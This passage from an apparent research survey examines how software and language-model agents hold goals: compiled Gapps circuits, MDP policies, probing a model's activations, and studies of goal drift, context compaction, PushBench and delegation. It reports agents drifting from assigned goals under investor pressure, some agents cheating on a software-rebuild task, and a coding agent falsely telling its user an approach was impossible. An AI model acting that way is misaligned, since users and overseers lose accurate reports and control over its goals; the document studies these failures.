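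The top-level goal is (ach stocked). The condition "in-stock" is true once the 500 bearings are in the warehouse, and "good-quote" is true while an approved supplier offers 500 by Friday for at most 12,000 euros. A separate perception component tracks these conditions and holds all of the agent's memory.

The compiler turns the rules into pairs, each consisting of a condition and an action:

1. It starts from the top-level goal and finds the rule that matches it.
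2. At a "do", it creates a single pair, whose condition is simply "true".
3. At an "if", it compiles both branches. It adds the condition p to every pair from the first branch and the opposite of p to every pair from the second, then pools them.
4. At another goal, such as (ach ordered), it finds the matching rule and compiles that in the same way.

The third step, for a goal that reduces to G′ if p is true and to G″ otherwise, is:

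$$
\text{eval}(\text{if}\ p\ \ G'\ \ G'') = \{(p \wedge c'_i,\ a'_i)\}\ \cup\ \{(\neg p \wedge c''_j,\ a''_j)\}
$$

Here the c's and a's are the conditions and actions from compiling each branch. For example, "accept-quote" starts with the condition "true". The three "ifs" around it then add that there is a good quote, that no order is open and that the bearings are not in stock. The whole program comes to six pairs:

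| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Bearings in stock | Wait |
| Not in stock, order open, delivery at the dock | Book it in |
| Not in stock, order open, nothing at the dock | Wait |
| Not in stock, no order open, good quote | Accept the quote |
| Not in stock, no order open, no good quote, quotes pending | Wait |
| Not in stock, no order open, no good quote, none pending | Request quotes |

The circuit tests these conditions repeatedly and outputs the action for the first one that is true. All the work with symbolic goals happens during compilation. The test for a good quote still contains the figure of 12,000, but nothing in the circuit means "get the bearings", and line 3 doesn't appear even in the rules.

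This circuit would handle the supplier's fire as well as the belief-desire-intention agent did. Suppose it accepts the good quote with the earliest delivery, which is Wednesday. While that order is open, the circuit ignores other quotes, including the later offer of Thursday delivery. When the supplier reports the fire, the perception component stops counting the order as open, and the circuit accepts the Friday supplier's quote. The open order keeps the agent to its choice, and the company would have to record that order anyway. The commitment is a little cruder than the belief-desire-intention agent's, because the circuit would need another rule to switch suppliers for a saving of 1,000 euros.

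Designers can also rank goals in Gapps. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* describes a robot that must avoid crashing, get a block into a room and, if possible, not bother people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't push it without hitting the wall, so it drops the least important goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The designer only has to state the order of priority, not foresee every combination of circumstances.

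Kaelbling and Rosenschein showed that the compiler is correct, meaning that each action "leads to" the goal whenever its condition is true. But for a goal of achievement, this only means that the action doesn't rule out eventually reaching the goal. An agent that only waited would pass this test at every step, as long as the bearings could still arrive some day. Kaelbling and Rosenschein wanted to require progress, but found it difficult to define in a way that suits every domain.

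They also give an unusual account of what it is for such a machine to have a goal. A variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which x has its present value. They write this as K(x, p), and define having a goal as:

$$
G(x, p) \equiv K(x,\ p \rightarrow N)
$$

A variable x has the goal p if its value carries the information that p would bring about N (for "Nirvana"), the single top-level goal. Under this definition, an agent commits itself to one option by losing information about the others. For example, a hungry agent might have a sandwich in the right-hand drawer and an apple in the left. If a variable further along in the agent loses the information about the apple, the agent has in effect committed itself to opening the right-hand drawer. The bearing circuit commits itself to the Wednesday supplier in much the same way, by ignoring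 other quotes.

### A policy in place of an intention

A designer could also leave out the rules and solve a Markov decision process. The solution, called a policy, gives the best action for every state of the world. The policy doesn't contain the goal, which affects it only through the rewards the designer assigns to outcomes.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, prove that a policy can match an agent with intentions move for move. The agent has a plan ψ for reaching the state it intends to bring about. The plan is a series of actions ψ₁ to ψₚ, which the agent expects to take it from state s₀ to state sₚ. The plan obeys a policy π if both prescribe the same action at every step:

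$$
\psi \text{ obeys } \pi \iff \pi(s_{i-1}) = \psi_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, p
$$

If the policy is optimal, every plan that the agent makes obeys it, provided that:

- both approaches use the same states, actions and probabilities;
- the agent always picks the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility;
- both approaches consider equally good options in the same order.

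The result still holds when the agent can't observe everything, if each "state" becomes a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world. With such strong assumptions, it isn't surprising that two perfect decision-makers facing the same problem do the same thing. The second assumption is particularly demanding because a belief-desire-intention agent usually chooses what to achieve before it works out how. It doesn't yet know what resources the plan will need or how likely it is to work.

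An intention can also be derived from a policy. Simari and Parsons start from the current state and follow the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until they reach a state that is better than those around it. They treat that state as the intention. Someone who has both the policy and the model of the world can therefore recover an intention that nobody stored. Deriving a policy from plans works less well. A collection of plans can serve as a policy if the agent does nothing in every state the plans don't cover, but Simari and Parsons admit that this policy wouldn't be very good.

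The main drawback of a policy is the work of computing it. In the simplified Tileworld, the robot can be on any square and every square may or may not contain a hole, so a grid n squares wide has n² × 2^(n²) states. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, calculate the totals:

| Width of grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
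| 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 | About 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | About 10³² |

They put the practical limit at grids 4 or 5 squares wide. For larger grids they used approximations, such as a policy that considers only the few nearest holes. These did better than the belief-desire-intention agent on a grid 7 squares wide, but worse on one 20 squares wide. Purchasing can run into the same problem. If each of 10 suppliers can be in any of four situations, there are about a million combinations, and with 20 suppliers about a trillion.

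Matthew Ginsberg made a similar objection to "universal plans", which prescribe an action for every possible situation, and extended it to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, defending the view that activity doesn't have to come from plans. Pengi doesn't need a separate entry for each situation, because it uses regularities in the game. For example, the bearing circuit's five conditions have 32 possible combinations, but it needs only six pairs. This reduction depends on a designer who knows which distinctions matter.

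### Having a goal by being predictable

Most people would readily say that the bearing circuit is trying to get bearings. Dennett would agree, since his intentional stance attributes goals wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. He distinguishes three stances for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer meant it to. From the intentional stance, we ask what it ought to believe and want, and assume that it will act rationally on that basis.

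Someone who knows nothing about the circuit's wiring could predict that it will turn to the Friday supplier after the fire. On Dennett's view, the circuit then has the goal of getting bearings whether or not any part of it stores that goal, and storing goals is only one way to build a system that has them.

The intentional stance has influenced attempts to measure how goal-directed an AI system is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One measure is how well a proposed utility function predicts what the system does. But a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not the goal. It may also have a different goal and behave as expected only while doing so is useful. Other researchers have proved that an observer can learn less about a system's goals if the system's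 internal model of the world differs from the real world.

The bearing order has the same difficulty. An agent whose goal is to keep line 3 running and an agent whose goal is simply to obtain 500 bearings will behave identically in most weeks. Their behaviour differs when the planner cancels the run on line 3, and by then a prediction based on past behaviour may be too late to prevent an unnecessary purchase.

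### Looking for a goal inside a language model

Since behaviour can mislead, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the system they studied, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it text maps of grids 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to move to a marked goal square, one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest.

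Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small program that learns to read specific information from those numbers. The probes recovered an approximate map of the grid. They identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and their estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

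Another probe predicted the model's next moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely recovered a longer plan. Its best score for getting the first five moves right was 7.3%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and came from the activations before reasoning. The map was also clearer in those activations, so reasoning seems to shift what the model represents from the whole route to the next step.

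This is good evidence that the model keeps track of things relevant to its goal, but weaker evidence that it represents the goal as a goal. The map marked the goal square just as it marked the walls, so a probe that finds the square may only be detecting a feature of the map. The prompt also gave the model its goal, so the experiment did not test an agent without an explicit goal.

It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing them in one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. A person or program should be able to change an explicit representation of intent as well as read it,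 and these activations don't yet meet that condition.

Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some grids. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key.

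Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually help in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this. A purchasing agent might similarly seek a discount because discounts are usually good, even when the planner cares only about Friday. The effect may be much larger or smaller in the more capable models that companies now use. But the experiment shows how an unwritten preference can interfere with a written goal without appearing anywhere a manager would look.

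*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems that use machine learning for parts of the belief-desire-intention loop. Several of these systems store their understanding of the world as text and use it to decide what to do. Agiollo and Omicini treat that text as a store of beliefs, although the systems' designers don't call it that. They criticise what they call "eliminativism", the growing tendency to treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once a learned model works well. They favour the belief-desire-intention architecture but grant that agents built around learned models perform remarkably well, and that leaving out these notions may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. They object that leaving them out makes larger systems harder to engineer properly, which is a separate question from whether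 an agent can pursue a goal.

### New goals and outside readers

In most of these systems, the designer fixed the goal before the agent started. If the planner later cut an order from 500 bearings to 350, someone would have to change a layer in a robot like Brooks's, or change the rewards and solve the model again for a policy. With Gapps, the designer could edit the rules and recompile them, which is quick enough if goals change once a month. But unless the designer had also added a rule for amending orders, the new circuit would detect the open order for 500 and wait for it to arrive.

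Kaelbling gives the agent a standing goal of following orders. The circuit takes each new command as a perceptual input and has rules for each type, such as "move" or "stop". Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that this works only for a few types of command, because the designer has to provide for each one in advance. For more variety, they suggest that the agent could apply the reduction rules to its current goal while it runs.

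They distinguish static goals, which are really just the designer's specification, from dynamic goals, which change while the agent runs. For dynamic goals, they find it convenient to describe the agent's action as a function f′ of its current goal and its information i. They also show that the goal is dispensable in principle:

$$
f(i) = f'(\text{extract}(i, g_0),\ i)
$$

The function "extract" computes the current goal from the information and the static goals g₀, so a function f of the information alone can produce the same actions. But that information has to include the planner's latest command, which the agent still needs to store and consult when it acts. By the definitions used here, a field that holds this command and that the planner can update is already a small intent component.

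A language-model agent handles new goals more easily because the planner can send it another message. Changing the goal at run time therefore requires stating the new goal explicitly, but that statement may be only an add-on. It competes with older messages and with whatever the model has learned to favour, as in the example of the useless key.

Other people and programs may also need to know what the agent is doing, but they can often find out enough without seeing its goal. A scheduling agent can check whether bearings are coming by looking up the open order, which gives the supplier, the quantity and the date. Neither the order nor the compiled circuit shows what the bearings are for. The designer's rules might, if they include the purpose and the reader can be sure they match the version now running.

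Reading a goal from inside a learned system is harder still. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations. Even with access, it would need to train probes on examples where it already knew the answer. Arghal and colleagues used 3,000 runs to train the probe that predicted moves. An estimate that is off by a square or two can help a researcher understand how a model navigates, but a controller enforcing a ceiling of 12,000 euros needs the exact figure.

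## How language-model agents keep or lose a goal over long tasks

A language-model agent usually gets its goal as text in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. Everything the agent does and learns afterwards goes into the same window. After three days of work on the bearing order, the planner's one sentence might come before hundreds of pages of quotes, stock records and emails.

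The model processes the sentence stating the goal again each time it chooses an action, but the sentence can still lose its influence. The text after it may become so long that the model makes poor use of what came at the start. That later text may also contain many examples of the agent doing something else, which the model then imitates. Or the software around the model may replace older text with a summary that omits part of the goal. Any of these can lead to goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal.

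Summaries are common because long tasks produce more text than a model can take in. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one model averaged 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) and 154 turns per problem on a set of programming tasks. When the model's context window fills up, the software replaces the older text with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. This is called "compaction". *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

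A larger context window does not guarantee that an agent will keep its goal over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that researchers often confuse long tasks, long context windows and long-term memory. An agent can get through hundreds of steps with a small window if its software keeps supplying the right information. If the software saves nothing, the agent starts its next session from nothing, however large its window is.

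### An investment fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran an early controlled test of goal drift. They put a language model in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave it a goal in the system prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited this goal and the others suited a competing goal, such as profit. Each quarter the agent received new money and decided what to buy and sell. It also received news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy investors, which put pressure on it to pursue the competing goal but contained no instructions to change course.

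Arike and colleagues scored drift as the drop in the share of money that went into the right stocks under pressure, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other.

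That stronger prompt was less effective when the agent had to switch goals. In the goal-switching test, the prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached 5 billion dollars, and then to minimise emissions. Most models drifted more after a longer first phase. They tended to score worse for failing to sell their old stocks than for buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs.

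Arike and colleagues then tested whether the goal faded simply because it was far back in the text. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone could not explain most of it. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the model was copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour.

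They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test is also rather indirect, because an agent that copies gibberish has stopped working, while a drifting agent keeps working towards something else. Still, imitation would explain why goal switching was so hard. A purchasing agent that has chosen the cheapest supplier 40 times has 40 examples of that choice in its context window, and only one instruction to put delivery first from now on.

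### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They measured drift at each step t from what the fund held at that moment:

$$
GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \left( \frac{B_{\text{system}}^{(t)} - B_{\text{misaligned}}^{(t)}}{B_{\text{total}}^{(t)}} \right)
$$

The B's are the amount in stocks that suit the goal, the amount in stocks that don't, and the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, so a fund with 8 million dollars in the right stocks and 2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Unlike a cumulative measure, the score returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

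Under the original pressure, every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o-mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, drifted. They then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for 10 more steps, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every model continued the same transcript, so a different transcript might have produced a different ranking.

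Goal switching revealed a similar gap between stating a goal and acting on it. The agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently detected when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now the sole objective and identified two stocks to sell. It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, although the system prompt told it to reinvest old holdings. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps.

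The goal-reversal test most resembles a planner changing her mind. After the same model had run the fund for profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without sending a message about the change. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. If the planner changed 500 bearings to 350 in the prompt without announcing it, some agents might therefore keep acting on the old number, which would still appear throughout their earlier messages.

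Menon and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the budget included money already invested. GPT-5-mini improved most, from imperfect results to consistent success after a takeover. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Some of what looked like drift was therefore probably uncertainty about what the prompt required.

Menon and colleagues also could not predict drift from how well a model obeyed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but inherited drift easily. The setting mattered too. In a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after a takeover. Drift scores measure only departure from the written goal, so they don't indicate whether departing from a goal like this one is bad.

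In all these tests the goal stayed in the prompt throughout, even for the agents that drifted. A second copy in a database would probably have made no difference unless something compared the portfolio with it. A program could do that by calculating the drift score every quarter and alerting someone when it rises. Neither team tested such a program, and it would work only because the researchers had already sorted the stocks by the goal they served.

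### What summaries leave out

Compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, can remove the text of its instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a piece of software from scratch under three rules: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and by the tenth summary an average of 1.93 rules were missing. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule could rarely be recovered. Rules were lost even though the prompt for writing the summary included an instruction to keep constraints.

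GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept track of what they were building because they could reread their own files. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why.

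Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of users' feature requirements, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. *Governance Decay* (2026) examines the same problem in seven model families, using company policies such as limits on what an agent may email to outsiders. A summary written to keep the task moving may leave out an old policy that doesn't bear on the current step.

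The quantity in the bearing order would probably survive compaction because it appears in the open purchase order. The rule about vetted suppliers might not, if it appears only in a message from the planner. Moving the rule to the system prompt is an easy remedy. In the software that Salle and colleagues used, the system prompt survives every compaction, and the agents lost the three rules because these were in the first user message. However, the trading experiments show that a model may not act on a rule even when its text remains in the context window.

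An agent can also lose an intention while keeping its goal. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to keep stray spaces and line breaks out of text copied from a terminal. The agent found a way to change the copy function and decided to use it, but its context window filled up and the software compacted it before the agent had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. In Bratman's terms, it had reopened a settled question without a new reason.

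Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent stuck to its decision in all 15 runs. With the standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The summary had headings for the goal and for key decisions, but these were of little use because the agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser didn't receive.

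The researchers' own compaction method keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and lets the agent search its earlier reasoning. The agent stuck to its decision in 24 of 35 runs with this method, and in 40 of 70 when the researchers blocked access to the reasoning. The agent could often work out what it had intended from what it had said and done, so an explicit record isn't always necessary. But 40 out of 70 is well below 15 out of 15, and the researchers were testing their own software on a single case.

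### Counting to a hundred

Suppose the planner asks an agent to collect current safety certificates from 100 suppliers. The agent could keep the request in view throughout and still fail by asking the same suppliers twice or stopping at 60. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark that measures this kind of failure.

In its main test, an agent searches a collection of software files for items that match a description, and submits their identifiers. There are 36 tasks, which ask for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items and allow between 30 and 180 steps. A separate program, the verifier, checks each submission. If D is the set of distinct identifiers submitted by step t, V(x) is 1 for a valid item x, and N is the target, then the agent succeeds once:

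$$
\text{valid count}_t = |\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}| \geq N
$$

Cai and colleagues compared three controllers. The standard one simply carries out the model's actions. The "verifier-gated" one also refuses to let the agent finish before the valid count reaches N. The state-tracking one does this too, and records which items the agent has submitted and which pages of search results it has seen. It removes duplicate submissions, and if the model asks for a page it has already seen, it fetches the next one instead. Each controller ran on two "backends", which are different pieces of software for running the model. The success rates were:

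| Model and backend | Standard | Verifier-gated | State-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, Native | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, LangGraph | 8.3% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1, Native | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1, LangGraph | 30.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| gpt-5.4, Native | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| gpt-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The prompt stated the task in every condition. The verifier-gated controller also stored the target outside the model and checked it whenever the agent tried to finish, so it counts as a small intent component by the definitions used here. It enforces roughly the commitment that Cohen and Levesque described, since the agent cannot give up the goal before achieving it unless it runs out of steps. Yet the controller raised success by at most 17 percentage points, and lowered it in one case.

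With the standard controller, gpt-5.4 on LangGraph stopped too early in 58% of runs, and 66% of its submissions were duplicates. Blocking the early stops raised success by less than 6 points, and the share of duplicates rose to 74%. Because much of the agent's work repeated what it had already done, it needed a record of its progress more than it needed to be held to the target.

Cai and colleagues also tested parts of the state-tracking controller separately, using gpt-4.1 on LangGraph. Filtering out duplicates did no better than verifier gating. Remembering which pages the agent had seen raised success to 44.4%, and adding duplicate filtering did not improve on that. The other 28 points came from a buffer of documents already found in searches, which the controller could use to make further submissions.

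With that buffer, the controller did part of the task as well as keeping the record. This may be why gpt-4.1-mini, which almost always failed by itself, matched much stronger models with the controller. The rise from 2.8% to 72.2% therefore overstates the benefit of just telling a model how far it has got.

Stronger models also needed less specialised help. Cai and colleagues tested two general memory systems, which save notes about earlier steps but don't enforce the count. With gpt-4.1-mini, the two systems succeeded in 0% and 5.6% of tasks. With gpt-5.4, both reached 72.2%, about the same as the state-tracking controller.

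In a harder test, each item was a small job, such as correcting a record and running a check on it. The standard and verifier-gated controllers completed none of the 24 tasks with any model. A controller that tracked the backlog completed 50% with gpt-4.1-mini but only 25% with gpt-5.4. The general memory systems completed 42% and 46% with gpt-5.4. Without help, gpt-5.4 didn't complete any items, which looks more like trouble using the test software than losing count.

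Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt, with instructions to track accepted items and the number remaining, did not increase the number of tasks completed.

State tracking also requires something that can check each item as it comes in. A program can check whether a safety certificate is valid and whether the agent has already submitted it. It would have more trouble checking how much progress the agent has made towards a good relationship with a supplier.

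### State kept in files

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, move much more of the agent's working state out of the context window. In an ordinary agent, the context holds everything the agent has seen and done so far, so it grows with every step. InfiAgent keeps plans, results and progress markers in a set of files F. At each step t it builds a new context c from the current state of the files and the last k actions, written a:

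$$
c_t^{\text{bounded}} = g(F_t,\ a_{t-k:t-1})
$$

With k set at about 10, the context stays roughly the same size however long the task takes. To read a long document, the agent calls a separate model that returns only the answer it needs.

Yu and colleagues asked agents to read 80 academic papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. They counted the papers for which the agent produced a summary based on the content, but did not judge the quality of the summaries. With files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash covered all 80 papers in every run. When a compressed history in the prompt replaced the files, their averages fell to 27.7 and 21.1 papers respectively. The average for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, fell from 67.1 to 3.2.

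These large differences don't isolate the value of storing the goal, because removing the files removes the plan, the results and the progress markers all at once. "Read these 80 papers" is also an easy goal to restate. As in PushBench, the difficulty is probably knowing which items are left.

Having a file is not enough. Salle and colleagues tested a version of compaction that saved the full history to disk and gave its location in the summary. On a task of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. InfiAgent's software loads the state of its files at every step, whereas Salle and colleagues' agents had to decide to open a long transcript and search it. However, the tasks also differed, and Salle and colleagues' agents already had their own work on disk.

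### Reminders and pending intentions

Information can be in the context window and still have no effect on what the agent does next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this "behavioral state decay". They add a second model, the memory agent, which watches the working agent and keeps a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts. After each step, the memory agent updates the store and decides whether to send the working agent a short reminder.

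In one customer-service test, a traveller claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the customer-service agent paid compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on verified records.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work, success rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer service. When Opus 4.6 also did the work, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points, so part of Sonnet's improvement may have come from getting advice from a stronger model. In another customer service comparison, the full system scored 61.2%, a version that sent a reminder at every step scored 61.5%, and a version that gave advice without a memory store scored 60.8%. The store made results more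 even across airline, retail and telecoms tasks but raised the overall average by only 0.4 points.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes something closer to an intent component. Its system stores pending intentions, each linked to the evidence behind it, and acts on one when current conditions call for it. For example, an agent might store the intention to chase the supplier if no delivery notice has arrived by Wednesday. With all three models it ran on, the system scored highest on two tests of whether an assistant acts at the right moment. Ordinary memory systems, which retrieve related records, sometimes did worse than no memory. They could find an old message but did not track whether the intention in it was still pending or now due.

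The study with the most dramatic result provides the weakest evidence. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built a game-playing agent whose controller stores a plan and feeds it to the model. With the store, the agent never abandoned its plan. Without it, the abandonment score rose from 0 to the maximum of 1. But Arjmandi measured abandonment against the plan that the store would have produced. The agent without a store never received that plan, so its failure to follow it is unsurprising. The results come from two or three runs of one game, and no version of the agent completed a level of any game.

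### What newer models change

The best evidence on models from late 2026 is *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which agents plan, build and test browser games. Each run takes hours and involves around a thousand model calls and several compactions. None of the agents drifted from the game they had to build. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra kept to the goal throughout, and its gpt-6.1-sol did so with rare lapses.

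On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's adherence to its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the work outside the plan still served the goal, and it typically covered additions approved after the agent had written the plan. An evaluator who measured drift against the original plan would have counted this work as a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests checking whether a temporary subgoal has come to dominate the overall goal. Evaluators need an up-to-date statement of the goal to compare the work with, even if the agent can manage without one.

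These results make the drift scores from 2025 mainly of historical interest. They also cast doubt on how far the PushBench figures apply today, since gpt-5.4 with general memory had already caught up with the specialised controller on the search tasks. The takeover results are harder to judge, because the game-building agents were continuing their own work and no investors were pressing them to do something else. Their success therefore does not show whether they would inherit another agent's drift. They could also see what they were making from the half-built game on disk, while a purchasing agent whose instructions are scattered across a long conversation has a less clear record of its goal.

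Compaction can still make a recent model lose a decision. Woolford and Suzuki ran their interrupted coding session on GPT-6.1 Terra 20 times with each of two methods. The model stuck to the original decision in 14 of 20 runs when it could see the earlier messages word for word, and in none when it had the standard summary. All 20 summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to change the copy function.

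## What has to pass from principal to agent when work is delegated

Delegation means handing a task to another agent together with some authority and responsibility for it. The receiving agent knows only what the handover contained, much like an agent whose context window has just been summarised. If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to collect quotes for 500 bearings without mentioning Friday or line 3, the second agent may come back with an excellent price for delivery in three weeks. How much of the principal's intent has to go with the task depends largely on how much the agent will have to decide for itself.

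### Relying on an agent and asking it

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone worked out a theory of this in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They use "delegation" very broadly. A delegates to B whenever A needs or wants an action of B's and includes it in its own plan. This can happen in three ways:

- In weak delegation, A counts on something that B will do anyway. The planner knows that a reorder rule buys 500 bearings whenever stock falls below 200, and she schedules line 3 accordingly.
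- In mild delegation, A brings about B's behaviour without asking for it. The planner books some bearings out of the warehouse early, so that stock falls below 200 and the rule places an order.
- In strict delegation, A asks and B agrees. The planner asks the purchasing agent for 500 bearings, and it accepts the task.

Weak and mild delegation don't require anything to pass from A to B, and B may not know that A is relying on it. The drawback is that B then can't warn A when something changes. If a colleague lowers the reorder threshold to 100, nobody knows to tell the planner.

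For strict delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, list what both sides must believe once they have agreed. They treat a task τ as an action α paired with the state of the world g that results from it:

$$
\text{Delegates}(A\ B\ \tau), \qquad \tau = (\alpha, g)
$$

A and B must both believe that A wants τ achieved and prefers to have B do it, that B can do it and intends to, and that B has committed itself to A. Each must also know that the other believes these things. These conditions don't include A's reason for wanting τ, so the planner and the agent can agree completely on the 500 bearings even if the agent knows nothing about line 3.

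Organisations usually add to this agreement by giving the agent resources and a duty that used to belong to somebody else, as Castelfranchi (2009) points out in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*. The purchasing agent, for example, needs access to a budget as well as a request.

A request can be closed or open. "Order 500 of this part from this supplier at 11,700 euros" is closed, because the agent only has to carry it out. "Get 500 bearings by Friday" is open, because the agent has to work out how. Principals often leave tasks open to save effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that a principal may also lack the information to be more specific. The planner cannot specify the best supplier on Monday if the relevant quotes arrive on Tuesday.

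She could also leave open whether to act at all, by saying "order more bearings if it looks necessary". The agent then has to decide what counts as necessary, and it can't do that sensibly without knowing what the bearings are for.

### From literal help to overriding the request

An agent can also do more than its principal asked, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help. To apply them to the bearing order, suppose the planner told the agent to order 500 from the Wednesday supplier.

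| Level of help | What the agent does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Places the order | The task as stated |
| Overhelp | Places the order and books a slot to unload it | The next steps in the planner's plan |
| Critical help | Buys the bearings from the Friday supplier after the fire | The result she wants, and her limits |
| Critical overhelp | Buys from the Friday supplier and books an unloading slot for Friday | The result, the limits and the next steps |
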